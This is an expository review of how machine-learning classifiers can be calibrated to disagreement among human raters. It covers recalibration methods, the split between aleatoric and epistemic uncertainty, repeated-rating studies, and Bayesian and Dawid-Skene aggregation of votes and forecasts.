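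Their first experiment uses artificial data, with points on a plane in three clusters. Everyone agrees that the first cluster belongs to category 0 and the third to category 2. For the middle cluster, 70% of answers are category 1 and 30% are category 2, so the majority label is always category 1. They used majority labels both to train a small neural network and then to recalibrate it.

Temperature scaling reduced the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against drawn answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, also reduced the first error and raised the second, to 9.70% and 9.65% respectively. A developer who had only majority labels would have thought all three methods were improvements.

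The reason is that the majority label hides the split in the middle cluster. The majority label there is always category 1, so the loss on those points keeps falling as the network's probability for category 1 approaches 1. The recalibration method therefore set the temperature to 0.62, which sharpened the probabilities. But only 70% of the answers drawn for those points are category 1, so a network that outputs nearly 1 is off by about 0.3 on them. If the three clusters are equally large, this contributes about 10% to the average error over all points, which is close to the result of all three methods.

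Tao and colleagues also prove two general results under simplifying assumptions. First, if a model's confidence in the majority answer already exceeds the share of raters who chose it, calibrating to majority labels gives a lower temperature than calibrating to the shares. Second, if a model's confidence does not depend on how much raters disagree, its error on an item grows with the disagreement.

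They propose several remedies, none of which requires retraining the model. The simplest is to fit the temperature to one randomly drawn answer per item instead of the majority label. A developer who has the full shares can use Dirichlet-Soft, a more flexible adjustment that can also move probability from one category to another. A third method needs only majority labels. It takes the average probability that the model assigns to categories other than the majority label, spreads that amount evenly over all the categories, and fits the temperature to these smoothed labels.

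Tao and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and two collections of photographs of skin conditions, with two models for each dataset. The table gives the error against drawn answers in percent:

| Dataset and model | No recalibration | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one random answer | Dirichlet-Soft | Temperature from smoothed majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
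| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.20 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.47 | 6.32 | 15.49 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |
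| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 7.36 |

Standard temperature scaling reduced the error in all eight cases, so the harm in the three-cluster experiment did not recur. These larger networks were overconfident even about majority labels, so the method produced temperatures above 1, which moved the probabilities toward the shares. But the temperatures were still too low. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the method gave 2.03, while fitting to the full shares gave 3.18.

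Dirichlet-Soft lowered the error by 55 to 87% compared with standard temperature scaling. The same flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases, so the gain came from the target rather than the flexibility.

Calibrating to one random answer per item gave an error within 0.6 percentage points of what the same method achieved with the full distribution of answers. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's networks did much worse with one fixed answer per photograph, but temperature scaling sets only a single number, so chance differences between raters average out over thousands of items. About 250 images were enough to bring the error on CIFAR-10H below 2%. For this purpose, a developer could ask one randomly chosen person about each item, which costs less than taking a majority vote.

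Smoothed majority labels reduced the error by between 9 and 77%. The method uses no information about raters and assumes that the model's average doubt is about as large as people's average disagreement. This assumption was badly wrong for one of the skin models, where the method gave a temperature of 3.98 and calibrating to the full shares gave 2.68.

The results for skin conditions deserve less weight because the dermatologists were simulated. Tao and colleagues generated nine or five opinions per image from a table of how often doctors confuse one diagnosis with another. Images with the same consensus diagnosis therefore have the same expected split, whereas real doctors would disagree more about some of them than others. An adjustment that moves probability between categories may suit such data unusually well. On the two datasets with real raters, Dirichlet-Soft's gains were 71 to 84%.

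The experiments also include a real case where calibration improved on average but the match to individual items got worse. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from the model's confidence in its favored answer to the average share of raters who chose that answer. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, it reduced calibration error to 2.65%, compared with 10.55% for standard temperature scaling. But it did worse on two measures that depend on how well the model does on each item: squared error (0.549 against 0.537) and log loss (0.934 against 0.886).

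### Whether a model's confidence follows disagreement

If models were less confident on exactly the items that divide people, recalibration would only have to correct their overall level of confidence. Recent tests suggest that ordinary models' confidence is related to human disagreement only weakly or not at all.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on one label per image and compared their uncertainty with the entropy of people's votes. They used CIFAR-10H and FER+, a set of face photographs for which up to ten people named the emotion shown. The rank correlation between model uncertainty and vote entropy was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The models tended to be somewhat less certain about images that divided people, but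 a site could not rely on their uncertainty to find those images.

Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on the finding that all eight models chose the same category, while people disagreed, on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because a single dissenter among about 50 people is enough for a CIFAR-10H image to count as divided. If every person clicked the wrong category 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images would count as divided. The eight models may also choose the same category while each gives it a probability of only 0.7.

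Training on shares seems to help. Pavlovic and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and on ambiguous digits that a generative model had made by blending two digits. Networks trained on people's soft labels were less confident about the images that people had found uncertain, but networks trained on the blended digits' original labels, which another model had generated, were not. People's most popular answer differed from the generated label on about a third of the images.

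A test of current language models found the weakest relationship between confidence and agreement. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to sort 498 written requests into three categories of politeness and to report their confidence. Five people had earlier scored each request on a scale from 1 to 25. If confidence followed agreement, it would correlate negatively with the spread of the five scores. For the six models tested, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14. It was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were slightly more confident where people disagreed more.

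The spread of five scores is a noisy measure of disagreement, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. The spread also includes differences that may not matter for the task, since people who give a request 19 and 25 may both consider it polite. Even so, Opus 5 was well calibrated on the same requests by the usual standard, with an expected calibration error of 0.046 against the dataset's single correct label. On average, its confidence predicted fairly well how often it would match that label, but it did not indicate how much people had disagreed.

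These two findings are compatible. Ibrahim and Zaki also report that the models were about as accurate on requests that divided people as on the others, with correlations of −0.01 and −0.03 for the two models they cite. A model that reports its chance of being correct would then have no reason to be less confident about the divisive requests. The prompt asked the chat models how confident they were in their own answer, not what share of people would agree with it.

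## Is disagreement chance or missing knowledge

A model's output of 0.7 may reflect uncertainty about its own answer or a prediction that people will disagree. Researchers usually class the first as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and the second as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or variation in the thing predicted. Classing disagreement as aleatoric treats a comment with a population share of 0.7 as a weighted coin that each rater tosses. But ten raters can also split 7 to 3 when each of them has a firm opinion. Whether their disagreement counts as chance depends on who is uncertain and about what.

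In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information could reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that it could not. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is the toss of a fair coin, which nobody can predict even with more information. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a person who speaks no Swahili and may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up.

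The line between chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) depends on the information available. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who measured a die's starting position and every rotation could in principle predict the roll. It credits Stephen Hora with arguing in 1996 that a clear and unique separation is often impossible. Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, wrote in 2009 that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", so an uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another.

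Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of Y given x, where Y is the outcome and x is all the information available to the predictor. All other uncertainty is epistemic. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 0.7. Adding information to x can lower it. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two categories overlap when a model is given one feature of each item but separate completely when it is given two. The model then needs more data to learn how to use both features, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty becomes epistemic.

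With rated comments, several people and systems can be uncertain about different things:

| Who is uncertain | About what | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A model that sees only the comment | Whether a randomly drawn reader will object | Nothing, once the model knows the population share |
| A model that also sees the reader's past answers | Whether that reader will object | More past answers, if the reader is consistent |
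| A site with ten ratings | What share of all its readers would object | More raters |
| A moderator | Whether the advice in the comment is dangerous | Evidence about the danger |

### Confidence in a prediction and variation among people

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that one number cannot express both a model's confidence and people's disagreement. Its example is a system that answers users' questions. The system should decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, so its probabilities should express confidence. But some questions are ambiguous, and people answer them differently, so its probabilities should also express the share of people who would give each answer. If the system spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, a user can't tell whether they are all reasonable or the system lacks the knowledge to choose between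 them.

The usual explanation of calibration allows both readings. Baan and colleagues observe that the predicted event can be either that a person chooses a certain label or that the model's answer is correct.

A model could remove the ambiguity by also reporting the probability that the true share is within 0.1 of its estimate. Suppose it outputs 0.5 both for an English comment, with strong evidence that readers divide evenly, and for a comment in a language it wasn't trained on. The second number might be 0.95 for the English comment, and it would be 0.2 for the other if the model assigned every share equal probability. Baan and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which the model's output represents variation among people and something else, such as a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes, represents uncertainty about that output. Most text classifiers learn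 from a single label per item, and that training doesn't reward them for representing uncertainty about their own correctness.

This is good advice, but Baan and colleagues also equate confidence in a prediction with epistemic uncertainty and variation among people with aleatoric uncertainty, which is too simple. Suppose exactly 70% of readers object to a comment, and a model estimates that share correctly and with no uncertainty. If the model predicts "harmful" and a developer checks the prediction against one randomly drawn reader, the prediction has a 30% chance of being wrong. That uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, because no further information about the share would reduce it. Uncertainty about whether 0.7 is the correct share would be epistemic.

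Researchers also commonly equate disagreement with aleatoric uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, attribute disagreement about emotions to an ambiguity "intrinsic to emotion concepts themselves". They trained a classifier on Reddit comments, each labeled with emotions by three to five people, then compared its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with how often the raters disagreed. Across 23 emotions, the rank correlation was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.78. The classifier tended to be more uncertain about emotions that divided the raters, although the interval is wide. But the same correlation could arise without any ambiguity in the concepts, if some people always read a curt reply as anger and others never did.

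### Two populations with the same share

Suppose two populations of raters judge the same comment. In population A, 70% of the raters always call it harmful and 30% never do. In population B, every rater has a 70% chance of calling it harmful each time a site asks. The population share is 0.7 in both.

The entropy of a randomly drawn rater's answer is also the same. It is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The populations differ only when the site knows something about the rater:

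| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who call the comment harmful | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Entropy of an unknown rater's answer | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Entropy once the site has that rater's earlier answer | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Chance that two different raters agree | 58% | 58% |
| Chance that one rater gives the same answer twice | 100% | 58% |

The 58% is the chance of two yes answers or two no answers, 0.7² + 0.3². In population A, all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing who will answer, so one earlier answer from that person removes it. In population B, an earlier answer doesn't help. By Gruber and colleagues' definition, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.21 in both populations if x is only the comment. If x also includes the rater, it falls to 0 in population A and stays at 0.21 in population B.

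So 0.7 is the correct probability for an anonymous rater in either population, but for a particular rater in population A the probability is 0 or 1. A filter that learned each reader's preferences could predict every reaction in population A, but in population B it could do no better than always guessing "harmful", which would be right 70% of the time.

Even the chance in population B may be another kind of missing knowledge. Psychologists have found that people's judgments change with their mood, the time of day and the weather, and someone who recorded all of this might predict the changes. Population B is random only in the sense that nothing on record predicts these changes.

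Asking each rater once about a single comment can't distinguish the two populations, however many raters answer. With a thousand randomly drawn raters, the number of yes answers varies around 700 in exactly the same way in both. Asking each rater once about many different comments is more informative. The strictest of Vidgen and colleagues' five annotators flagged more than eight times as many tweets as the most lenient. If all five had been equally likely to flag any given tweet, chance would almost never have produced such a large gap, so these annotators were not like population B. But the counts don't show how many of the same tweets the strictest annotator would flag again, and finding that out requires asking the same person twice.

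### How often raters repeat their own answers

Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that report how well annotators agree with themselves. In many of the 56, annotators gave both answers in a single session, so they may have remembered their first answer.

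*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with a longer gap between ratings. In it, 22 speakers of German and English judged whether 96 texts were hateful, then judged them again two to eight weeks later. On average, they repeated 74.5% of their own answers, while two different raters agreed 64.2% of the time.

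These two rates are enough to estimate how much the raters resemble population A. Let r be one rater's own probability of saying yes to an item, p the average of r over all raters, and v its variance. Two different raters agree with probability

d = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

and one rater agrees with their own earlier answer with probability

s = the average of r² + (1 − r)² = d + 2v

So (s − d)/(1 − d) equals v/(p(1 − p)), the fraction of the variance in answers that comes from lasting differences between raters. This fraction is 1 in population A and 0 in population B. It can also be computed from averages over many items and for questions with more than two answers.

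*Consistency is Key* reports the same two rates for four other tasks, which 16 American raters repeated after two weeks. Two of the tasks were entailment, where raters judged whether one sentence implies another, and anaphora, where they judged whether an expression refers to something.

| Task | Two raters agree | One rater repeats an answer | Variance from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
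| Hate speech (22 raters) | 64.2% | 74.5% | 29% |
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

By this estimate, between 66 and 85% of the variance came from people who did not give the same answer twice, so the raters were closer to population B than to population A. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and *Consistency is Key* used 50 items per task that earlier raters had disagreed about. Both rates would probably be higher on more ordinary items.

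The calculation also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent draws with the same probability. Raters who remember their first answer will repeat it more often, which makes them look more like population A than they are. *Consistency is Key* reviews two older experiments in which consistency fell as the time between answers grew. Raters who change their minds for good, or who stop paying attention, will look more like population B. In the hate-speech experiment, half of the texts were shown the second time in the other language, but this doesn't explain the inconsistency, because raters repeated 76.9% of their answers to those texts and 72.3% of their answers to texts shown in the same language.

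Individual raters in that experiment repeated between 20% and 91.6% of their answers. Someone answering by coin toss would repeat about half, so the rater at 20% had probably changed standards or mixed something up, despite passing every attention check. The majority label was steadier than most individuals. It still changed on about 12% of the texts, although the same 22 people voted both times, whereas in population A it could not have changed.

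Other evidence points toward population A. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that raters in an entailment task chose only one label in 83% of responses, although they could select several. The researchers conclude that much of the variation lies between individuals, most of whom make clear judgments. But a rater in population B also gives a single definite answer each time, and that answer can change. The entailment raters in the table above changed more than a quarter of their answers within two weeks.

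Repeated ratings on a scale are better evidence. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored images again after five months. Their new scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged on a five-point scale how similar two texts were in meaning and in form. They agreed with one another much less about meaning than about form, but when they repeated the task, they gave exactly the same rating for meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for form in 18. We would expect this if people hold different but stable views of what counts as similar in meaning, though 24 cases are very few.

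Asking raters the same question twice shows whether the variation is between people or within them, but not why it occurs. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed that items are subjective if raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagree with both. To test this, two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed about the anaphora and sentiment items, and the labels had no significant relationship to how often raters disagreed with each other or with themselves.

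The variation in one person's answers can also have a structure that coin tosses lack. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". When the expert did this again weeks or months later, the new labels agreed with the old ones only slightly better than chance. But in two of the myths, the expert had often started the same functions one step earlier or later than before. This is only one reader, but it shows how answers that look random when compared one by one can follow a pattern.

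### What a second rater reveals

Asking a second rater, rather than the same rater twice, shows how much of a model's uncertainty comes from missing information about the item. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this from an example about X-rays. A model predicts whether a bone will need a cast, and for a large group of scans it outputs 50%. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, with any doctor as likely to say yes as no. Or half of the scans may clearly require a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. If one doctor labels each scan, half of the labels will be yes in either case, so the model is calibrated and the labels can't show why it is uncertain.

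Asking a second, independent doctor to read the same scans can show whether they are ambiguous or clear. If the scans are ambiguous, the doctors' answers will be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, so they will disagree on half of the scans. If the scans are clear, the doctors will never disagree.

A model can't express this difference with a single probability. A higher-order predictor instead outputs a mixture, which is a set of possible probabilities with a weight on each. It would put all the weight on 50% for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the clear ones. A developer can check the predictor by grouping all the items that receive the same mixture. It is higher-order calibrated if, in every group, the true shares occur in the proportions that the mixture gives.

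Nobody observes a true share directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues compare the mixture with groups of k independent answers per item, which they call k-snapshots. Using k = 1 gives ordinary calibration, and k = 2 gives the pairs of answers that Johnson and colleagues used. For yes-or-no questions, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor that matches the snapshots perfectly has an average error in the shares of at most 1/(2√k), when the predicted and true shares are paired as closely as possible. The bound is 0.16 with ten raters per item and 0.05 with a hundred.

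The mixture makes it possible to divide the total uncertainty. Let p stand for the possible shares, p̄ for their weighted average, and H for entropy. Then:

H(p̄) = average of H(p) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p)]

The left side is the total uncertainty about one answer. The average of H(p) is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the share. The difference in brackets is the epistemic part. The total is 1 bit for both kinds of scan, but it is all aleatoric for the ambiguous scans and all epistemic for the clear ones.

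The division also separates the two comments for which a model should output 0.7. For the familiar comment, all 0.88 bits of uncertainty are aleatoric. For the comment with an unfamiliar slang word, the model puts a weight of two thirds on a share of 0.95 and one third on a share of 0.20. The weighted average entropy of those shares is 0.43 bits, so the remaining 0.45 bits are epistemic.

Any predictor that outputs a mixture can produce aleatoric and epistemic estimates, but they may have no relation to the real world. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if the predictor is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the true average entropy of the items in the group, and its epistemic estimate equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the items' true distributions from the group's average. The theorem requires no assumptions about how the data arise. As with ordinary calibration,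 the guarantee applies only to the average of a group, not to each comment in it.

Pairs of answers are enough if uncertainty is measured by 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy. Two raters disagree at a rate of 2p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is exactly twice that rate. Entropy requires larger snapshots. When Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10H photographs, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as the snapshots grew, including beyond two votes.

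The photographs with the most epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, which people identified easily. A developer could reasonably collect more photographs like these. The photographs with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or otherwise unclear, but they included a cat in a person's arms that divided the annotators for no obvious reason. Some annotators may have had a different rule for such pictures or clicked carelessly. It's impossible to tell which from the votes, because each one came from a different person.

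For the same reason, higher-order calibration can't distinguish population A from population B. Two different raters agree 58% of the time in both populations, and larger snapshots also have the same distribution in both. The correct mixture puts all its weight on 0.7, so the decomposition gives 0.88 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even in population A, where every rater's answer is fixed.

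The mathematics would work if the developer applied it to each pair of comment and rater instead of each comment. Each snapshot would then be two or more answers from one rater to the same comment. In population A, these answers always match, as with the clear scans, so the 0.88 bits would be epistemic. In population B, they match only 58% of the time, as expected by chance, so the 0.88 bits would be aleatoric.

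The method can also mislead if the answers in a snapshot aren't independent. Suppose a company sends each comment to two raters from the same regional office, and in population A everyone in an office shares the same view. The two raters will always agree, as the doctors did about the clear scans. The company would conclude that its model can't tell harmful comments from harmless ones, when readers actually disagree about every comment.

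### Conflicting definitions

Some critics would abandon the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about what they mean, several of which contradict each other. It describes a learner who has concluded that the probability of a yes is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. One school defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining possibilities, so the learner's is as high as it can be. Another defines it as the number of possibilities that remain, so the learner's is close to its minimum, because only two are left. A third defines it as the item's distance from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

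This is the position of someone who knows that the raters are like population A and is waiting for one of them to answer. The entropy decomposition is a version of the disagreement view, so it classifies the uncertainty as epistemic, whereas counting possibilities gives almost no epistemic uncertainty. Both views describe the raters correctly but define epistemic uncertainty differently. A developer can avoid the dispute by reporting the two agreement rates, which don't depend on the definition.

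The schools also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Some include everything that the best available type of model would still get wrong with unlimited data, while others include only what no model could predict from the input. For example, a classifier too simple to recognize sarcasm might output 0.7 for all comments of a certain form, even though 95% of readers object to the sincere ones and 45% to the sarcastic ones. Much of this uncertainty comes from the classifier's limitations, but the first definition still counts it as aleatoric, so a developer might wrongly conclude that readers are divided about all of these comments. Another school holds that the terms only indicate which uncertainties a practitioner intends to reduce, in which case calling rater disagreement aleatoric would mean deciding not to investigate it.

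Standard methods for estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't separate them well in practice either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for many methods. The epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones. A high aleatoric score from such a method is therefore weak evidence that people disagree, since the model may just be unfamiliar with the item.

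*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce. Items come in two kinds, and all the training data are of the first kind, whose labels are fair coin tosses. Items of the second kind all have the same label, which is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model has to predict it. The model should output 0.5. Its uncertainty is entirely about a fixed fact, so the entropy decomposition counts the full bit as epistemic. But the training labels are unrelated to that fact, so no quantity of them reduces the uncertainty, although a single label from the second kind would remove it.

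Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data collected differently would reduce. A defender of the old definition could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data, and Young accepts that most researchers would say so if asked. But Young points out that many systems apply the definition literally, for example by sending uncertain items out for more labels of the same kind. Calibration checks don't reveal this problem, because 0.5 is the correct probability given the information the model has.

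The difference between population A and population B is a practical case of Young's second kind. Someone who considers the two equally likely should expect a rater to repeat an answer with probability 0.79, halfway between 1 for population A and 0.58 for population B. Asking a million more raters once each would not change that estimate. But a single rater who gives two different answers rules out population A, and if ten raters all repeat their answers, population B becomes very unlikely, because all ten would do so only 0.4% of the time in that population.

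Comparing the outputs of several trained networks, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, would not distinguish population A from population B. Young trained groups of eight networks on a noisier version of the example, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits. The estimate based on their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because all eight had learned the same correct average. Networks trained on single answers from either population would all converge on 0.7.

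Young's example is extreme because the training data contain nothing of the kind the model needs. If they contain a little, more labels do reduce the uncertainty, but the number required is inversely proportional to the useful fraction. If one answer in a thousand happens to be a repeat, getting ten repeats takes about 10,000 answers, so asking for repeats on purpose takes far fewer.

Asking raters twice need not make the share much less precise either. Suppose 29% of the variance comes from lasting differences between raters, as in the hate-speech experiment, and a site can pay for twenty answers about a comment with a share of 0.7. Twenty raters who answer once give a standard error of 0.10, and ten who answer twice give 0.12. If the raters are like population A, the second answers add nothing and the standard error is 0.14, but the site will soon notice that nobody changes their mind and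 can spend the rest of its budget on new raters.

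## How the share of votes relates to the probability of a fact

Some questions have answers that do not depend on what the raters think. Suppose a post says that a vitamin cures malaria. A health site asks ten people whether the claim is false, and seven say it is. The site wants the probability that the claim is false. The share of votes is only evidence about that probability, though it still estimates the chance that another rater would call the claim false. With seven votes out of ten, the probability that the claim is false could be 97%, 69% or 23%, depending on how accurate the raters are and how common false claims are.

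### From votes to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the votes with the site's prior probability π that the claim is false, for example the fraction of similar posts that make false claims. Suppose each rater is right with probability a, whether the claim is true or false, and raters make mistakes independently of one another.

If the claim is false, the seven raters who said so are right and the three others are wrong, which has probability a⁷(1 − a)³. If the claim is true, the seven are wrong and the three are right, which has probability (1 − a)⁷a³. Dividing the first by the second gives (a/(1 − a))⁴. With k votes for "false" and m votes for "true", the rule is:

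odds that the claim is false = π/(1 − π) × (a/(1 − a))^(k − m)

For seven votes out of ten, this gives:

| Prior probability | Accuracy of each rater | Odds that the claim is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 29.6 to 1 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

The formula depends on the lead, k − m, not the share. Votes of 4 to 0, 7 to 3 and 52 to 48 all have a lead of four, so they give the same probability, although the shares are 100%, 70% and 52%. A vote of 70 to 30 has the same share as 7 to 3, but its lead is 40, which leaves practically no doubt at an accuracy of 0.7 and an even prior.

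The share of votes can be close to the probability of a fact, but this depends on the number of raters. With an even prior and ten raters who are each right about 55.3% of the time, six votes give a probability of 60%, seven give 70%, and eight give 78%. If a hundred equally accurate raters voted 70 to 30, the probability would be above 99.9%.

The share of raters who agree can serve as the probability of a fact if it is calibrated for that fact, meaning, for example, that 70% of the posts that 70% of raters call false do make false claims. A site that has checked enough posts can test this, and if the shares aren't calibrated, it can use the observed frequencies instead.

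### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Checked posts also show how accurate each rater is, but checking them takes a lot of work. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate error rates from the answers alone. The paper deals with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true entry may be unavailable.

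Their model gives each rater a separate set of error rates for each possible correct answer, because a rater can be good at spotting false claims and bad at recognizing true ones. A strict rater might call 90% of false claims false, but also 50% of true claims. A vote of "false" from this rater multiplies the odds that the claim is false by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5). A vote of "true" divides those odds by five, because the rater calls 50% of true claims true but only 10% of false ones.

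The method alternates between two steps, described in Toloka's documentation for its DawidSkene software. One step uses the current estimates of each rater's error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer for every item. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. A program can start from the vote shares and repeat the steps until the estimates barely change. Raters who often disagree when the rest of the panel agrees end up with high error rates, so their votes count for less.

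The answer that most raters give can be the less probable one. Suppose three raters, each with an accuracy of 0.6, say that a claim is true, and one with an accuracy of 0.95 says that it is false. With an even prior, the odds that the claim is false are 19/1.5³, or about 5.6 to 1. That is a probability of 85%, although only 25% of the raters said the claim was false.

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If most of them believe the same medical myth, the model will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and assign a high error rate to the few who are right. Difficult items cause a related problem because many raters get them wrong together. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, find that the model fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, which biases training data. They add terms for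 an item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from poor ones and how easily a rater can guess the answer. This should help with claims that leave raters unsure, but a claim that nearly everyone gets wrong can produce the same pattern of ratings as an easy one.

Shared errors are also a concern when the raters are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates how models' answers correlate across many questions, without using the true answers, and uses these correlations to combine the models' answers. Its methods consistently beat majority voting. But two models can agree often because both are usually right or because they make the same mistakes, and their correlation alone doesn't show which.

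### Votes and confidence

A vote records which answer a rater thinks more likely, but not how sure the rater is. If ten raters are each 60% sure that a claim is false, all ten vote "false", so the share is 100% while their average confidence is 60%.

A majority of raters can vote that a claim is false even when their average probability that it is false is below 50%. Suppose seven raters think there is a 55% chance that the claim is false, and the other three, who know the subject, think there is a 5% chance. The share who vote "false" is 70%, but the average probability that the claim is false is 40%.

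Raters' average confidence can differ from the probability that their combined evidence supports. Suppose ten people are each 60% sure of a fact. If they have all read the same article, they share one piece of evidence, and the right probability is 60%. If each has an independent piece of evidence and the prior is even, each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5. The combined odds are then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

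Researchers who average forecasts often push the result toward 0 or 1, a practice called extremizing, mainly because forecasters may have different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees heads should put the probability of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined probability is also 2/3, but if they saw heads on separate flips of the same coin, it is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so we can't tell from their forecasts alone which combined probability is right.

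Averaging can also give too high a probability. If one forecaster sees heads and the other sees tails on a separate flip, they report probabilities of 2/3 and 0 that the coin is two-headed, which average to 1/3. The right answer is 0, because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

A common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. A power of 2 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, which is correct for two separate flips that both land heads, while a power of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as is correct for a shared flip. Satopää and colleagues model forecasters who each see part of a common pool of information. In their model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm, except in degenerate cases, and the best power tends to be larger when forecasters know more and their knowledge overlaps less.

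*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a second cause, unrelated to forecasters having separate evidence. A forecaster who should say 0.95 can err upward by at most 0.05 but downward by as much as 0.95, so random errors pull the average toward 0.5. Taking the median avoids this second problem but not the first.

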